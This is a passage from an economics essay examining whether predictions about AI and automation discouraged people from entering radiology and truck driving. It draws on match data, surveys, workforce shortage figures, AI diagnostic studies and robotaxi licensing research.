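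The lower fill rate is also a misleading measure of entry, because programmes have been adding places. Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026) reports that diagnostic and interventional programmes offered 5% more places than the year before. Diagnostic radiology filled all 1,176 of its places in 2023 and 1,238 of 1,268 in 2026, so it took on 62 more trainees despite the lower fill rate.

### What students said about AI

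Surveys of medical students make the situation look much worse than the match does. Ridley, in *Are U.S. medical students avoiding radiology due to AI?*, describes one by Christian Park and colleagues, who contacted radiology interest groups at 32 American medical schools between November 2017 and April 2018. Of the 156 students who replied, 44% said AI made them less enthusiastic about radiology. These students had joined a radiology group, so their answers ought to matter more than those of medical students in general. But students who are less enthusiastic may still apply. Of the comments they wrote in their own words, 30 were negative, 27 positive and 59 neutral.

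*Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Bin Dahmash, Alabdulkareem and colleagues, 2020) reports an April 2019 survey of 476 students at three medical schools in Riyadh. More than half of those who ranked radiology first agreed with the statement "The uncertain impact of AI makes me worried to choose radiology as my career". The students also ranked specialties twice, once as they really saw them and once as if AI were not a consideration. Radiology was a top-three choice for 125 students in the real ranking and for 139 in the hypothetical one. Bin Dahmash and colleagues found that the difference was not statistically significant, but they used a test meant for two separate groups, when the same students had answered both questions. Their detailed results imply that AI pushed radiology out of the top three for 32 students and into it for 18, a net loss of 14. A test designed for paired answers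 would put this difference close to the usual threshold for significance. Counting only the students AI put off would more than double the apparent loss.

For *Impact of artificial intelligence on the choice of radiology as a specialty* (2020), Brandes, D'Ippolito and colleagues emailed 360 students in São Paulo in February 2019 and got 101 replies. Only 26 had ever considered radiology, and 18 of them had since given up the idea, 11 because of AI. That is a high proportion of a very small group, and students often change their minds about specialties anyway. Brandes and colleagues also found that a local residency programme with 12 places had a long list of candidates in 2019, as it had in 2015.

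For *Attitudes and perceptions of Thai medical students regarding artificial intelligence in radiology*, Angkurawaranon, Inmutto and colleagues (2024) surveyed 352 students at two Thai medical schools between February and June 2022. About 29% agreed that they were "less likely to consider a career in radiology" given the advance of AI, while 44% disagreed. Only 13.6% of those invited replied. A British survey published in 2020 found that roughly half agreed with a similar statement, and a 2024 study found that about 20% did. These figures suggest that the fear has faded, but they come from different countries and kinds of samples.

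More recently, a survey asked 401 Canadian medical students and residents how much AI had influenced their choice of specialty. According to RT Medical's summary, 2.5% (about ten people) called it "extremely influential", 57% said it had a slight or moderate influence, and 35% said it had none. Concern was greater among those drawn to radiology, a third of whom said AI discouraged them, while 13% found it encouraging. Respondents who expected AI to reduce demand for radiologists were half as likely to be interested in the specialty. RT Medical takes this to mean that the belief changes people's career paths, but it could equally be that people who never liked radiology are more willing to believe it has no future.

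Even if all these students meant what they said, the number entering radiology need not have fallen, because there were more applicants than places. In 2023 about 650 more people ranked an advanced diagnostic programme than there were places in all of radiology. If AI had put off another 300, there would still have been enough to fill every place. Losing them would mainly have changed who got in. US seniors filled 86% of advanced places in 2009, 58% in 2015 and 69% in 2026, and graduates of osteopathic and foreign medical schools took most of the rest.

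That surplus is now much smaller. In 2026 only about 230 more people ranked an advanced programme than there were radiology places, and some of them preferred another specialty. Another fall like the one since 2023 would use up the surplus, and after that each student put off by AI could mean one fewer trainee. The match results from 2018 to 2026 are therefore a poor guide to what a new scare would do.

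### Canada, and specialties that did lose students

The number of students ranking diagnostic radiology first in the Canadian match fell sharply between 2010 and 2020, but this is weak evidence that Hinton's prediction put them off. He made it in 2016, so it can only have affected rankings from 2017 onwards. A fall that was already well under way by then needs another explanation. American students were also losing interest in some of the years before 2016, because of the job market.

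Students do sometimes turn away from a specialty. American radiation oncology, which treats cancer with radiation, had long been one of the hardest specialties to enter, but in the 2019 and 2020 matches it could not attract enough applicants to fill its places. The main worry was jobs. Programmes had been adding trainees for years while shorter courses of treatment reduced the work needed for each patient, and doctors in the field were openly warning of a surplus. Because these doctors would later train and hire the students, their warnings were probably more persuasive than a computer scientist's opinion of what software will do in five or ten years. An unusually high failure rate in the 2018 board exams made matters worse. The specialty has since recovered, and in 2026 it filled 179 of the 183 places open to new graduates.

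Emergency medicine had a similar drop in 2023, when it filled only 81.8% of its places and left 554 empty. Two years later it filled 97.9%. Radiology's only comparable drop since 2009 ended in 2015.

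## Radiology in the United States and Britain: why there are too few radiologists

Radiology training programmes in the United States have filled almost all their places since 2018, yet American hospitals still have trouble hiring radiologists. British programmes fill an even larger share of their places, but Britain has fewer radiologists per person than the United States. In both countries, the amount of work has grown faster than the number of people qualified to do it.

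### The American shortage

Estimates of how fast the number of American radiologists has grown vary with the method of counting. The economist Christoph Herpfer, quoted in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), puts the growth at about 10% over ten years. The Harvey L. Neiman Health Policy Institute, the research arm of the American College of Radiology, found an increase of 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions* gives 12% for 2010 to 2022, barely more than population growth. Over that period, the number of radiologists per 100,000 people rose from 11.1 to 11.5.

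Caseloads grew by about 25% between 2018 and early 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Radiology Business' *Imaging volumes continue rising, but not all radiologists shouldering the same burden* gives 31% for what appears to be the same study, which covered 46 million scans at about 170 sites. The number of radiologists at these sites rose by nearly 24%, and the average number of scans each one read per day hardly changed, from 49.1 to 49.4. Some radiologists cut back sharply, while the busiest quarter went from 56.6 scans a day to 73.9. Scan counts understate the growth in work, because a CT scan takes much longer to read than a chest X-ray. These sites also added radiologists faster than the country did, so they may have hired some away from other employers.

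Pay, vacancies and waiting times are better evidence of a shortage. Radiologists' average pay rose 9% in 2025, to $571,000. In May 2026 a recruiting site counted 7,469 job advertisements, 1,470 of them open for more than 60 days. The turnaround time for Medicare patients' scans more than doubled between 2014 and 2023, with 87% of the increase coming in 2021–2023 (AuntMinnie, *Imaging turnaround times continued to climb in 2024*). In a 2023 survey, 69% of radiologists said their organisation was understaffed (Radiology Business, *‘Understaffing is ubiquitous’ in radiology, according to new ACR/RBMA workforce survey*).

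Demand has grown partly because the population is ageing. Between 2010 and 2020 the number of Americans aged 65 or over rose by 38.6%, according to *AI solutions to the radiology workforce shortage*, while the total population grew by 7.4%. Doctors also order scans more readily than they used to. Waite (2026), in *diagnostic stewardship*, argues that they now order many scans without a particular diagnosis in mind.

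Medicare is the largest funder of residency training, and in 1997 Congress capped the number of residents Medicare would support at each hospital. Hospitals can pay for more themselves, and radiology residency places still grew by 33% between 2010 and 2025. But new places increase the number of radiologists only slowly, and the Neiman institute found that the share of radiologists who left each year rose from 1.1% in 2014 to 2.5% in 2022. Most of that rise came before the pandemic.

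The 2016 forecast can have added very little to the shortage. Only 53 training places were left empty on Match Day in 2019 and 2020, while the higher leaving rate takes roughly 500 radiologists out of the country's workforce every year. The earlier slump in interest, which came mainly from a poor job market, could have done more harm, because any trainees missing from the 2015 intake would have started work around 2021, just as reports began to take much longer. *The U.S. Radiologist Workforce* (2025) describes similar earlier swings from fears of a surplus to complaints of a shortage.

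The Neiman institute expects the shortage to last. If the number of residency places stays the same, its researchers project that the number of radiologists will grow 25.7%, from 37,482 in 2023 to 47,119 in 2055, according to HealthDay's *Current Radiologist Shortage Projected to Persist to 2055*. If places increase, they project 52,591. The institute expects demand to rise 16.9% to 26.9% over roughly the same period, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *No end in sight for radiologist shortage*. This assumes that scanning rates stay as they are. Demand could easily be much higher, because caseloads at the 170 sites grew about as much in some six years as the institute expects for the whole country in thirty.

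### Britain: unfilled need and frozen recruitment

The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* puts the UK's shortfall of consultants (senior specialists) at 32%, or 2,313 full-time equivalents. The college measures the shortfall against a staffing standard, its estimate of how many consultants the National Health Service (NHS) would need to meet demand within their contracted hours. The 32% is a share of the number needed, and the figures match if temporary staff count towards the existing total. The NHS has 4,396 permanent consultants and 466 temporary ones, so adding the missing 2,313 gives 7,175, of which 2,313 is 32%. To meet the standard, the NHS would have to employ nearly half as many consultants again.

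The college represents radiologists and campaigns for more of them, so its standard calls for some caution. Hospitals get many scans read outside contracted hours, and the college counts that as a sign of too few staff even though the work gets done. The college itself says that doctors request too many scans that don't help patients, and cutting those would shrink the shortfall without any hiring. But patients are waiting, and in 2024/25 radiology departments took longer than their 28-day target to report on more than a million scans.

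The number of consultants grew by 4.3% between 2024 and 2025, while complex imaging in England, mostly CT and MRI, grew by 9% in the year to 2024/25. The gap was narrower over five years, when the number of consultants grew by an average of 3.9% a year and complex imaging by 5.9%, but that still adds up to about 10% more complex scans per consultant. Emergency departments are a large part of the reason. The number of CT scans they requested doubled between 2016/17 and 2023/24, while the number of emergency patients per head of population stayed about the same.

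To keep up, the NHS spent a record £362 million in 2025 on private reporting companies, staff overtime and short-term locums. The Royal College of Radiologists calculates that the money would pay 3,033 full-time consultants, which is more than the shortfall, but the NHS would find it hard to hire that many. About three in ten NHS consultants already work part-time for the reporting companies, so the NHS is partly buying extra hours from its own staff.

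A shortage of funded training posts, rather than of applicants, limits how many radiologists Britain trains. The fill rate for first-year posts has not dropped below 99% since at least 2013, and competition rose from about 4 applications per post that year to 11 in 2025. Doctors can apply to several specialties, so the 2025 figure overstates how many want radiology most. But because nearly every post was filled, more applicants could not have produced more radiologists. English hospital trusts must pay half the yearly cost of each post, and some turn down posts that the NHS offers them. Hopes for AI could have made officials less willing to fund training, but the number of trainees still grew by 5% a year over the past five years, and the college blames the funding system.

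Some hospitals are also not hiring radiologists who have already trained. In 2025, 38% of departments had a recruitment freeze at some point, up from 19% in 2024. In 12% of departments the freeze was still in force and covered all radiology recruitment, and in another 18% it covered only new posts. One radiologist who passed the specialist exams in March 2025 did not find a job until December because hospitals kept cancelling positions for lack of money. Measuring Britain's shortage by vacancies would make it look much smaller, because posts that hospitals cannot afford to advertise would not be counted.

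### How well AI reads scans

Geoffrey Hinton predicted that deep learning would outperform radiologists within ten years at most, a period that ended in October 2026. It now outperforms them on some kinds of scan, but the published evidence doesn't yet show that it does so across a radiologist's full range of work.

Software did well on narrow tasks early on. Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, describes a model released in 2017 that could detect pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has since cleared hundreds of radiology tools, but most of them look for one finding in one type of image, and accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points at a hospital that didn't supply the training data. Newer tools can lose less accuracy. Hall (2026), in *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI*, reports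 on software that, on outside data, had an 89% chance of rating a random patient with prostate cancer as more suspicious than a random patient without it.

General-purpose models might remove the need for a separate tool for every finding. In September 2025, *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* reported that the best of them, GPT-5, correctly diagnosed 30% of a set of difficult cases, compared with 83% for radiologists. Companies have released several generations of models since. *ClinEdge* (Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan, 2026) tested seven leading models on 32 real cases with the patients' own scans and found that the models tended to stop looking after finding the first abnormality. The researchers chose cases with features known to mislead, so the test isn't a fair sample of ordinary work, but it does show a serious weakness, because patients can have more than one thing wrong with them.

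The company Aidoc has tested software that drafts a whole report from the images. *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) reports that independent specialists reviewed more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray cases without knowing which reports were written with the software. They found important discrepancies in 2.4% of CT reports written with it and 4.4% of those written without it, compared with 3.3% and 4.8% for chest X-rays. These are the company's own preliminary results, and they measure radiologists working with AI, so they can't show how safe the software would be alone.

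Software has also done well in trials before and then worse in practice. The FDA approved an earlier kind of software for reading mammograms in 1998, and by 2010 American clinics were using it on about 74% of mammograms. Mousa describes a large study in which clinics that adopted it did 20% more biopsies but did not find more cancer.

### How much time AI saves

Better readings don't reduce the number of radiologists a hospital needs unless they also take less time. In the British census, 58% of departments used AI to help interpret images. Of these, 13% said it had reduced their workload, 15% said it had increased it, and the rest saw no change. Radiologists have to check what the software flags, and Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that this can slow them down. Only 11% of departments had software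 that drafts reports, but 24% of those said it had reduced their workload. These are department heads' impressions, and some of the tools were new. American companies make bigger claims. A founder of Rad AI told Quiroz-Gutierrez that its software saves radiologists nearly an hour per shift, and WKNO's *How AI is reshaping radiology* (2026) describes new "AI-native" practices that claim to be more efficient.

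Langlotz (2025), in *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce*, estimated how much of radiologists' working time AI could save within five years. Langlotz listed the tasks that fill a radiologist's day, estimated how each type of AI would change the time each task takes, and multiplied the effects together. For mammograms, Langlotz assumed that software could clear half as normal without a human reading them, and that drafted reports would save 20% of the time on the rest. That leaves 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the original work, a saving of 60%. For CT, software would clear only 3% of scans, so the same two steps save about 22%. Over the whole job, the estimated cut in hours is 33%, with a range of 14% to 49%. Langlotz had to guess many of the inputs. The best published figure for report drafting was a 15% gain in productivity, for X-rays only.

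Langlotz nevertheless considers job losses unlikely, because he expects growth in imaging to more than make up for the saving. The 33% estimate doesn't really support that, since work would have to grow by 49% in five years, or about 8% a year, to keep radiologists' hours where they are. At the recent American growth rate of nearly 5% a year, hours would fall by about 14%. Langlotz notes that the volume of CT, MRI and similar scans has nearly doubled in a decade, but even if all imaging grew that fast, hours would fall by about 5%. If AI saves only 14%, growth of just over 3% a year is enough. Langlotz also expects hospitals to adopt the tools gradually, and where there are too few radiologists, part of the saving would go towards clearing the backlog. Job losses may therefore be unlikely, but growth in imaging alone doesn't guarantee that. If demand grows as slowly as the Neiman institute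 projects, a 33% saving would probably leave a surplus of radiologists.

Faster reading may increase demand for scans, as it seems to have done when hospitals replaced film with digital images. Mousa cites a Vancouver hospital where radiologists' productivity rose by 27% for X-rays and 98% for CT within a year. In the United States, imaging per insured patient increased by 60% between 2000 and 2008, as doctors began to order scans they would once have thought too slow to be useful. Radiologists had to read all of those extra scans, but they may not have to if automation makes reading faster again.

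### The rest of the job

Many people say radiologists have survived because reading scans is only part of their job. They also advise other doctors, decide how to scan a patient, carry out procedures and teach. How much this protects them depends on how much of their time they spend reading scans, and estimates of that differ widely. The last column below shows how many radiologists a hospital would need for every 100 it has now if software did all the reading and nothing else changed.

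| Source | Time spent reading | Radiologists still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Mousa, citing a 2012 study of three hospitals | 36% | 64 |
| Royal College of Radiologists, British consultants | 48% | 52 |
| Langlotz, average of two studies (includes procedures) | 67% | 33 |
| Langlotz, assumption for less academic practices | 80% | 20 |

Even the lowest estimate implies a large fall in staffing. Herpfer expects radiologists to spend the time they save on their other tasks, but that requires someone to pay for more of those tasks. Gans and his co-authors concluded some years ago that people would still have to choose images, interpret the software's output and sometimes overrule it, but that other specialists might do this work.

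Hospitals can already separate reading scans from the rest of a radiologist's job. Private companies read about 28% of CT scans for British hospitals, often remotely. Of the department heads who responded to the census, 89% were worried about communication with the doctors who had requested the scans, and 90% about extra work such as double-checking reports. In Garicano, Li and Wu's terms, radiology looks like a moderately strong bundle, because a remote reader, human or machine, can take over much of the reading, but someone at the hospital then has to do more checking and explaining.

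### Who may sign the report

American rules also keep radiologists employed. Medicare and Medicaid, the government insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor makes the final reading. The FDA has much stricter requirements for software that works without a doctor, which must be able to detect and reject images it can't read reliably. Mousa adds that malpractice insurers often exclude diagnoses that no doctor has reviewed, because one software fault could harm many patients. A few tools have overcome these obstacles. One screens photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes, and its maker accepts liability if clinics use it as approved.

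Some hospital managers believe rules are now the main obstacle to replacing radiologists with AI. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*, an opinion piece that disagrees with these managers, quotes Mitchell Katz, the head of New York City's public hospitals, as saying that AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists". Governments and insurers could change these rules much faster than medical schools can train radiologists.

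Hinton's advice was bad for students choosing a specialty in 2016, who have finished training in a market with high pay and plenty of vacancies. It could still prove right for later students. Doctors who matched into radiology in 2026 will mostly finish training in the early 2030s and may work into the 2060s, and the strong demand of the past ten years is weak evidence of what demand will be for most of their careers.

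## Truck drivers: licensing fell where driverless cars appeared, but is there a shortage?

Radiologists train for about ten years after college, while most Americans who want to drive a tractor-trailer can get the licence within a few months. If a forecast puts people off truck driving, licensing should therefore fall quickly. The loss should also be easier to reverse than in radiology, because people who stayed away can still join later if pay rises and driverless trucks haven't arrived.

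### What forecasters expected

In the December 2016 White House report *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*, President Obama's economic advisers estimated that automated vehicles could threaten or substantially change 2.2 to 3.1 million American jobs. They multiplied the number of people in each driving occupation by the share of jobs they thought was at risk. They thought 80% to 100% of about 1.7 million heavy-truck jobs were at risk, which made up more than half of the total. They set no date and did not subtract jobs that the technology might create.

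In May 2017 Goldman Sachs predicted that American drivers could lose 25,000 jobs a month when the switch to autonomous vehicles was at its fastest, and it expected most of those drivers to be truckers. According to Salman, *Information Technology and the U.S. Workforce*, a National Academies report from the same year, predicted that self-driving vehicles would be widespread by now and would significantly affect the employment of long-haul truckers.

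In *Driverless?* (2018), Steve Viscelli, a sociologist who had worked as a trucker for his research, estimated that about 294,000 long-distance drivers were most at risk, roughly a sixth of all heavy truck drivers. About 211,000 of them worked for truckload firms, which haul a full trailer for one customer. The other 83,000 had better-paid jobs with parcel companies and firms that combine several customers' freight. Viscelli accepted that trucks would drive themselves on highways, but he also considered drivers' other work, such as handling freight and dealing with customers. He thought people would still drive in cities and hand trailers over to driverless trucks near the highway. The White House estimate for heavy trucks was about five times as high as his, mainly because the advisers treated nearly every job in the occupation as exposed.

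### Licences where the robotaxis were

Salman tested whether people quit truck driving, or never started, once they had reason to believe vehicles could drive themselves. The study uses robotaxis because driverless trucks were still too rare for many people to see up close. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, started carrying the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in 2017. It expanded to San Francisco in 2021 and to Los Angeles and Austin by 2024. Salman used Waymo's maps to identify 136 zip codes where the public could hail a driverless car. Google searches for "Waymo" were concentrated in the same places.

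The California part of the study uses the state's count of active licences in each zip code from 2012 to 2025. Of about 28 million licences, some 550,000 were Class A commercial licences, the kind needed to drive a tractor-trailer. Salman compared zip codes that got robotaxis with others in the same county that did not. Before the launches, the Class A share of licences moved similarly in both groups. Afterwards, it fell by 0.6 to 1 percentage point in the zip codes with robotaxis, relative to the others.

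That is a surprisingly large fall, between a fifth and about a third of California's average Class A share of only 2.8%. The records also count everyone who holds a valid licence, including people who aren't due to renew for years. Robotaxis could hardly have led so many drivers to drop their licences so soon, particularly in Los Angeles, where Waymo opened only in 2024.

Some of the drivers may have moved away because of rising rents, if Waymo chose to launch in neighbourhoods that were becoming more expensive. Salman adjusted for age, education, earnings and population density, but measured them only once, for 2017–2021, so this doesn't account for how a neighbourhood was changing. The zip codes with the most robotaxi trips also had the lowest Class A shares in 2025, but this is weak evidence that robotaxis reduced licensing, because busy, well-off districts would have few truck drivers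 and many taxi rides anyway.

### Friends in San Francisco

To get round the problem of where Waymo chose to launch, Salman turned to New York State, which had no robotaxis. People there could still hear about them from friends in Phoenix or San Francisco. Facebook publishes an index of how likely people in any two zip codes are to be friends, and Salman used it to calculate each New York zip code's exposure:

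E(i,t) = Σⱼ [S(i,j) / Σₕ S(i,h)] × A(j,t)

Here S(i,j) is the friendship index for zip codes i and j, and A(j,t) is 1 if zip code j had robotaxis in year t and 0 otherwise. If places with robotaxis make up 0.5% of a zip code's total friendship score, its exposure is 0.005. Exposure rises whenever Waymo opens somewhere new, and most in the zip codes with the closest ties to that place.

The New York records cover 211,147 Class A licences issued between 2015 and 2023. When a zip code's exposure was one standard deviation higher, the Class A share of licences issued the next year was 0.23 percentage points lower, or about 9% of the average share. The margin of error is wide, from about 2% to 15%. The records don't distinguish first licences from renewals, so the fall includes both people who never became truck drivers and people who stopped.

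Among people aged 42 or younger, licensing fell by 41 basis points. This fits the idea that people with more working years ahead have more to lose, although younger people may also see more about self-driving cars online. Both estimates are too imprecise to show that younger people reacted more strongly.

The best evidence that the fall has something to do with automation is that, after the full set of adjustments, the Class B share of licences did not fall with exposure. People need a Class B licence to drive buses and single-unit trucks. These drivers mostly work locally and spend more of their time on jobs that a self-driving system can't do, such as loading freight or helping passengers. The Class B result also helps to rule out a problem with Salman's measure of licensing. From December 2019 New York issued ordinary licences regardless of immigration status, and a surge in those would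 have lowered the Class A share even if no trucker had quit, but it would have lowered the Class B share too.

Salman then ran placebo tests, replacing each zip code that had robotaxis with a similar one elsewhere in the country that didn't, and measuring New Yorkers' friendships with people there. These friendships had no statistically significant effect on licensing, so having friends in big, prosperous cities isn't enough to explain the result.

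Zip codes whose residents have many friends in San Francisco could still differ from their neighbours in other ways that affect licensing. Within the same county, zip codes with above-average exposure had more graduates (15% of residents, compared with 12%) and higher earnings. Salman adjusted for both, but the timing still leaves some doubt. The Phoenix launch in 2017 had no detectable effect on licensing the following year. Licensing clearly fell in 2022 and 2023, after Waymo had expanded in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix. Salman attributes this to New Yorkers having closer ties to San Francisco than to the Phoenix suburbs, so the news reached them faster.

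But the freight market also turned down in 2022, and long-haul drivers suffered more than local ones. People in better-educated places may have had other jobs to go to, and so left long-haul trucking sooner. The comparison with Class B drivers can't rule this out, and the placebo tests only partly do. Even so, Salman provides the most careful evidence in any of the modern cases that people leave or avoid an occupation before machines can do the work. I would put more weight on the direction of the effect than on its size.

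### Longer hours, higher pay and fewer mortgages

Salman also used the American Community Survey, a large national survey, to study people who were still driving. Where exposure was one standard deviation higher, drivers worked about 12 minutes more a week and earned about 2.6% more. Slightly fewer had a mortgage, though that result was only borderline significant. Drivers who fear for their jobs might well save more and borrow less. The higher pay is also consistent with employers having to pay an obsolescence rent.

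However, the survey asks about the past year in a way that means its figures for hours and pay reflect only the Phoenix launches, which had little visible effect on licences. Without a clear fall in the number of drivers, there should be no obsolescence rent.

A separate panel of households recorded their purchases. After the San Francisco launch, households headed by a driver and with above-average exposure spent $2.60 (15%) more a month on alcohol and tobacco. Salman treats this rise as a sign of anxiety, and no other occupational group showed it. But about half the "drivers" in this panel are factory workers and machine operators.

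### Why 180,000 is probably too high

Salman extrapolates from New York to the whole country. On this estimate, the United States would lose 9% of its two million heavy truck drivers, or 180,000, if everyone's exposure rose by one standard deviation. Given the margin of error alone, the loss could be anywhere from about 40,000 to 300,000. The 180,000 estimate is more than 60% of the number of jobs that Viscelli considered most at risk.

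The larger problem is that the study compares neighbouring areas, whose drivers often work for the same employers. Two neighbouring zip codes might each have 100 truck drivers working out of the same depots. If news from San Francisco leads nine drivers in the first zip code to quit, the depots still need 200 drivers, so they hire nine people from the second. The first zip code now has 91 drivers and the second 109. Comparing the two would show a large effect, even though the total number of drivers hasn't changed.

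Pay would adjust across the country as well. Suppose the number of people willing to drive at current pay falls by a fraction s. Firms then raise pay, which brings some drivers back and leads firms to make do with fewer. The fall in employment is

s × d / (d + e)

where d is the percentage by which firms cut the number of drivers they want when pay rises by 1%, and e is the percentage by which the number of willing drivers grows. If d is 0.5 and e is 2, which are invented but reasonable values for a job that people can learn quickly, a 9% drop in willingness reduces employment by only 1.8%. That is about 36,000 drivers, and pay rises by 3.6%.

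Salman's own national check also suggests a smaller number. In the American Community Survey, one standard deviation more exposure was associated with a 1.2% fall in truck drivers' share of the labour force, which would be about 24,000 of two million drivers. That estimate may be too low, because the survey data end in 2021 and include delivery drivers. Meanwhile, the number of heavy truck drivers grew from the roughly 1.7 million counted by the White House advisers to almost two million by 2022, so any loss would mean that the occupation grew less than it otherwise would have.

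None of these figures measures the effect of the 2016 and 2017 forecasts. Salman's method compares people who heard more about robotaxis with people who heard less, so it can't detect the effect of news that reached everybody. Salman thinks that effect could be larger.

### What worried drivers planned to do

Drivers who fear automation don't necessarily leave trucking. *How Do Workers Perceive the Risks from Automation* (Shoag, Strain and Veuger, 2021) surveyed drivers through a panel run by RAND, an American research institute. In 2019 recruiters approached 1,237 long-haul drivers at truck stops in Oklahoma, Louisiana and Texas. Only 123 answered the online survey, and 96 finished it.

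Of those who answered, 15% were very worried about driverless vehicles and 29% somewhat worried. Just over half expected them to outnumber human-driven vehicles within 50 years, and about a quarter expected far fewer trucking jobs within ten years. The most worried drivers were also the most likely to plan to invest in the job by buying a truck or getting an endorsement (an extra permission on a commercial licence for work such as carrying hazardous goods).

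Shoag and colleagues explain this as a race for the remaining jobs. If there will be work for only half the drivers, each has a reason to become better qualified than the others, but if they all do, they have all spent the money and there are still only half as many jobs. Drivers might be more willing to leave if they knew how little retraining costs. Half of them thought a community college course cost more than $600, while the average student pays close to nothing after financial aid. Worried drivers who thought college was cheap did not show the tendency to seek endorsements.

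That last finding rests on very few people. About 36 respondents counted as very concerned, and if they were like the rest, only about 18 of them thought college was cheap. Drivers who were already planning to leave may also have looked up the price. Other answers suggest the opposite of that finding, since drivers who expected the industry to shrink quickly were 41 percentage points less likely to say they would stay in it.

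Shoag and colleagues also calculated whether staying might be worth the risk. The first three rows of this table give their estimates of a driver's future earnings, in today's money. The last two rows follow from those estimates, assuming college is free and a driver who stays spends $5,000 on qualifications.

| | Driver aged 35 | Driver aged 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps driving | $718,700 | $509,000 |
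| Loses the job and does not retrain | $461,700 | $301,500 |
| Leaves now for community college | $580,800 | $363,300 |
| Stays, with an even chance of keeping the job | $585,200 | $400,250 |
| Stays only if the chance of keeping the job is above | 48% | 32% |

With a 50% chance of keeping their jobs, both drivers do better by staying, so telling them the true price of college wouldn't change much. The younger driver is close to the point where leaving would be better, while the older one does better by staying unless the chance of keeping the job drops below about a third. Shoag and colleagues found that if trucking pay stopped growing, only the younger driver would do better to leave.

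The survey and Salman's study are compatible because they cover different people. A survey at truck stops can't reach anyone who decided against trucking. Cavounidis and colleagues add that people who take up a threatened job are likely to think the threat is remote, so drivers' opinions may not reflect what everyone else believes.

### Is the workforce ageing because of dread?

Cavounidis and colleagues began their study of horse-team drivers as a study of modern truckers, and they return to truckers at the end. They repeated their comparison of entry and retention rates by age for male truck drivers in 2005–2006 and 2015–2018. Using a monthly government survey, they compared truckers with a group of occupations that truckers often come from or move to and that computers seemed unlikely to take over.

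Men aged 30 to 45 became much less likely to start driving trucks, while most older men became more likely to. Drivers aged 46 to 56 became more likely to stay. This resembles what happened to the teamsters in the 1910s. Contrary to what Cavounidis and colleagues expected, entry among men of 30 and younger, who should have the most to fear, changed about as much as it did in the comparison occupations.

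The comparison group is also a weakness. Apart from cooks, it consists of managers, supervisors and farmers, and people reach those positions at a different age than they might start driving a truck. Most of the years between the two periods came before the forecasts of 2016 and 2017, and those years include a deep recession. Cavounidis and colleagues call the evidence on the number of truckers and their pay "very mixed", and they left out their own weak results for fear of misleading readers. They conclude that the ageing makes anticipatory dread more credible but doesn't prove it.

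There should also be less dread among truckers than among, say, radiologists, because dread depends on a job being hard to leave. Someone who has spent a few months and a few thousand dollars on a licence can leave without losing much, unless they have also bought a truck.

### Are truck drivers scarce?

In 2021 the American Trucking Associations, which represents trucking firms, estimated that the industry was short of 80,000 drivers and that the gap could pass 160,000 by 2030. The 80,000 is about 4% of heavy truck drivers. The association measures the shortage against a staffing standard, the number of drivers it thinks the country's freight requires. Cavounidis and colleagues note that the association called the shortage "historic" and also reported large pay rises and a high average age, all of which fit their model.

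The association was already reporting a shortage in 2005, when it estimated the gap at 20,000 drivers and projected 111,000 by 2014. Hardly anyone was worried about driverless trucks then, so fear of automation can't be the reason that firms complain of shortages.

Stephen Burks and Kristen Monaco found instead, in *Is the U.S. labor market for truck drivers broken?* (2019), that the market for drivers worked about as well as those for other manual jobs. When pay rose, more people became drivers, and there was no sign of a lasting shortage. High turnover was concentrated in the large long-distance truckload firms, where it averaged 94% a year between 1995 and 2017.

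High turnover can look like a shortage. A firm with 1,000 trucks and 94% turnover has to hire 940 drivers a year to stay the same size. If it takes three weeks to replace each one, about 54 trucks are idle at any time, and the firm will report that it is 5% short of drivers. Yet many of the drivers who left are working for a competitor. Halving the turnover would halve the number of idle trucks, even if no one new entered the occupation. A National Academies committee that studied drivers' pay and working conditions in 2024 also treated keeping drivers as the main problem.

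People can also join the occupation quickly. Research that Salman cites found that the largest group of new truckers had been out of work, and many others came from construction or other transport jobs. Trucking firms reply that many applicants have poor driving records or fail drug tests, and that few people want to spend weeks away from home. That is a fair description, but it mostly means that firms would have to pay more or organise the work differently to get the drivers they want, which can still count as a shortage at current pay.

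Events after 2021 favour the economists. Freight rates dropped in 2022 and stayed low for about three years, and firms that had struggled to find drivers now had too little work for them. If fear of automation had caused the shortage, the shortage should have continued, since nobody had withdrawn the forecasts. A temporary boom in demand explains both the shortage and its end much better.

Drivers seem to be scarce again. Fung (2026), in *The Most Polite Trucker in America Is a Driverless 18-Wheeler*, reports that businesses complain of an acute shortage and that road freight is becoming more expensive. Paxton (2026), in *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*, finds that firms have increasing trouble hiring, despite good wages. But higher freight prices alone are poor evidence of a driver shortage, because diesel prices rose 62% between late February and mid-October.

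Government rules have reduced the number of people who may drive trucks. Since June 2025, federal policy has been to take drivers off the road if they fail an English test at a roadside inspection. In September 2025 the Department of Transportation moved to stop most foreigners without permanent residence from holding commercial licences. It estimated that about 194,000 of the 200,000 licence holders in this group would lose their licences at renewal. That is more people than in Salman's extrapolation, and they would leave regardless of what they expect from driverless trucks. The rules could also distort later studies of licensing, because a drop in licences among immigrants in 2025 or 2026 might look like a response to Waymo.

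### Driverless trucks in late 2026

At most a few hundred driverless trucks carry freight in the United States. Cavounidis and colleagues remarked in 2024 that such trucks had been "five years away" for a decade, and Paxton writes that many start-ups failed in the early 2020s. The industry has made real progress since.

Aurora, the leading driverless trucking company, began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody at the wheel in May 2025. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat because the truck's manufacturer asked it to. That autumn, Trucking Dive reported that Aurora had five driverless trucks and a second route, 600 miles from Fort Worth to El Paso, which is too far for one driver to cover easily in a day. The company expected to have ten driverless trucks by the end of the year, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses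 Continue in Q3* (2025).

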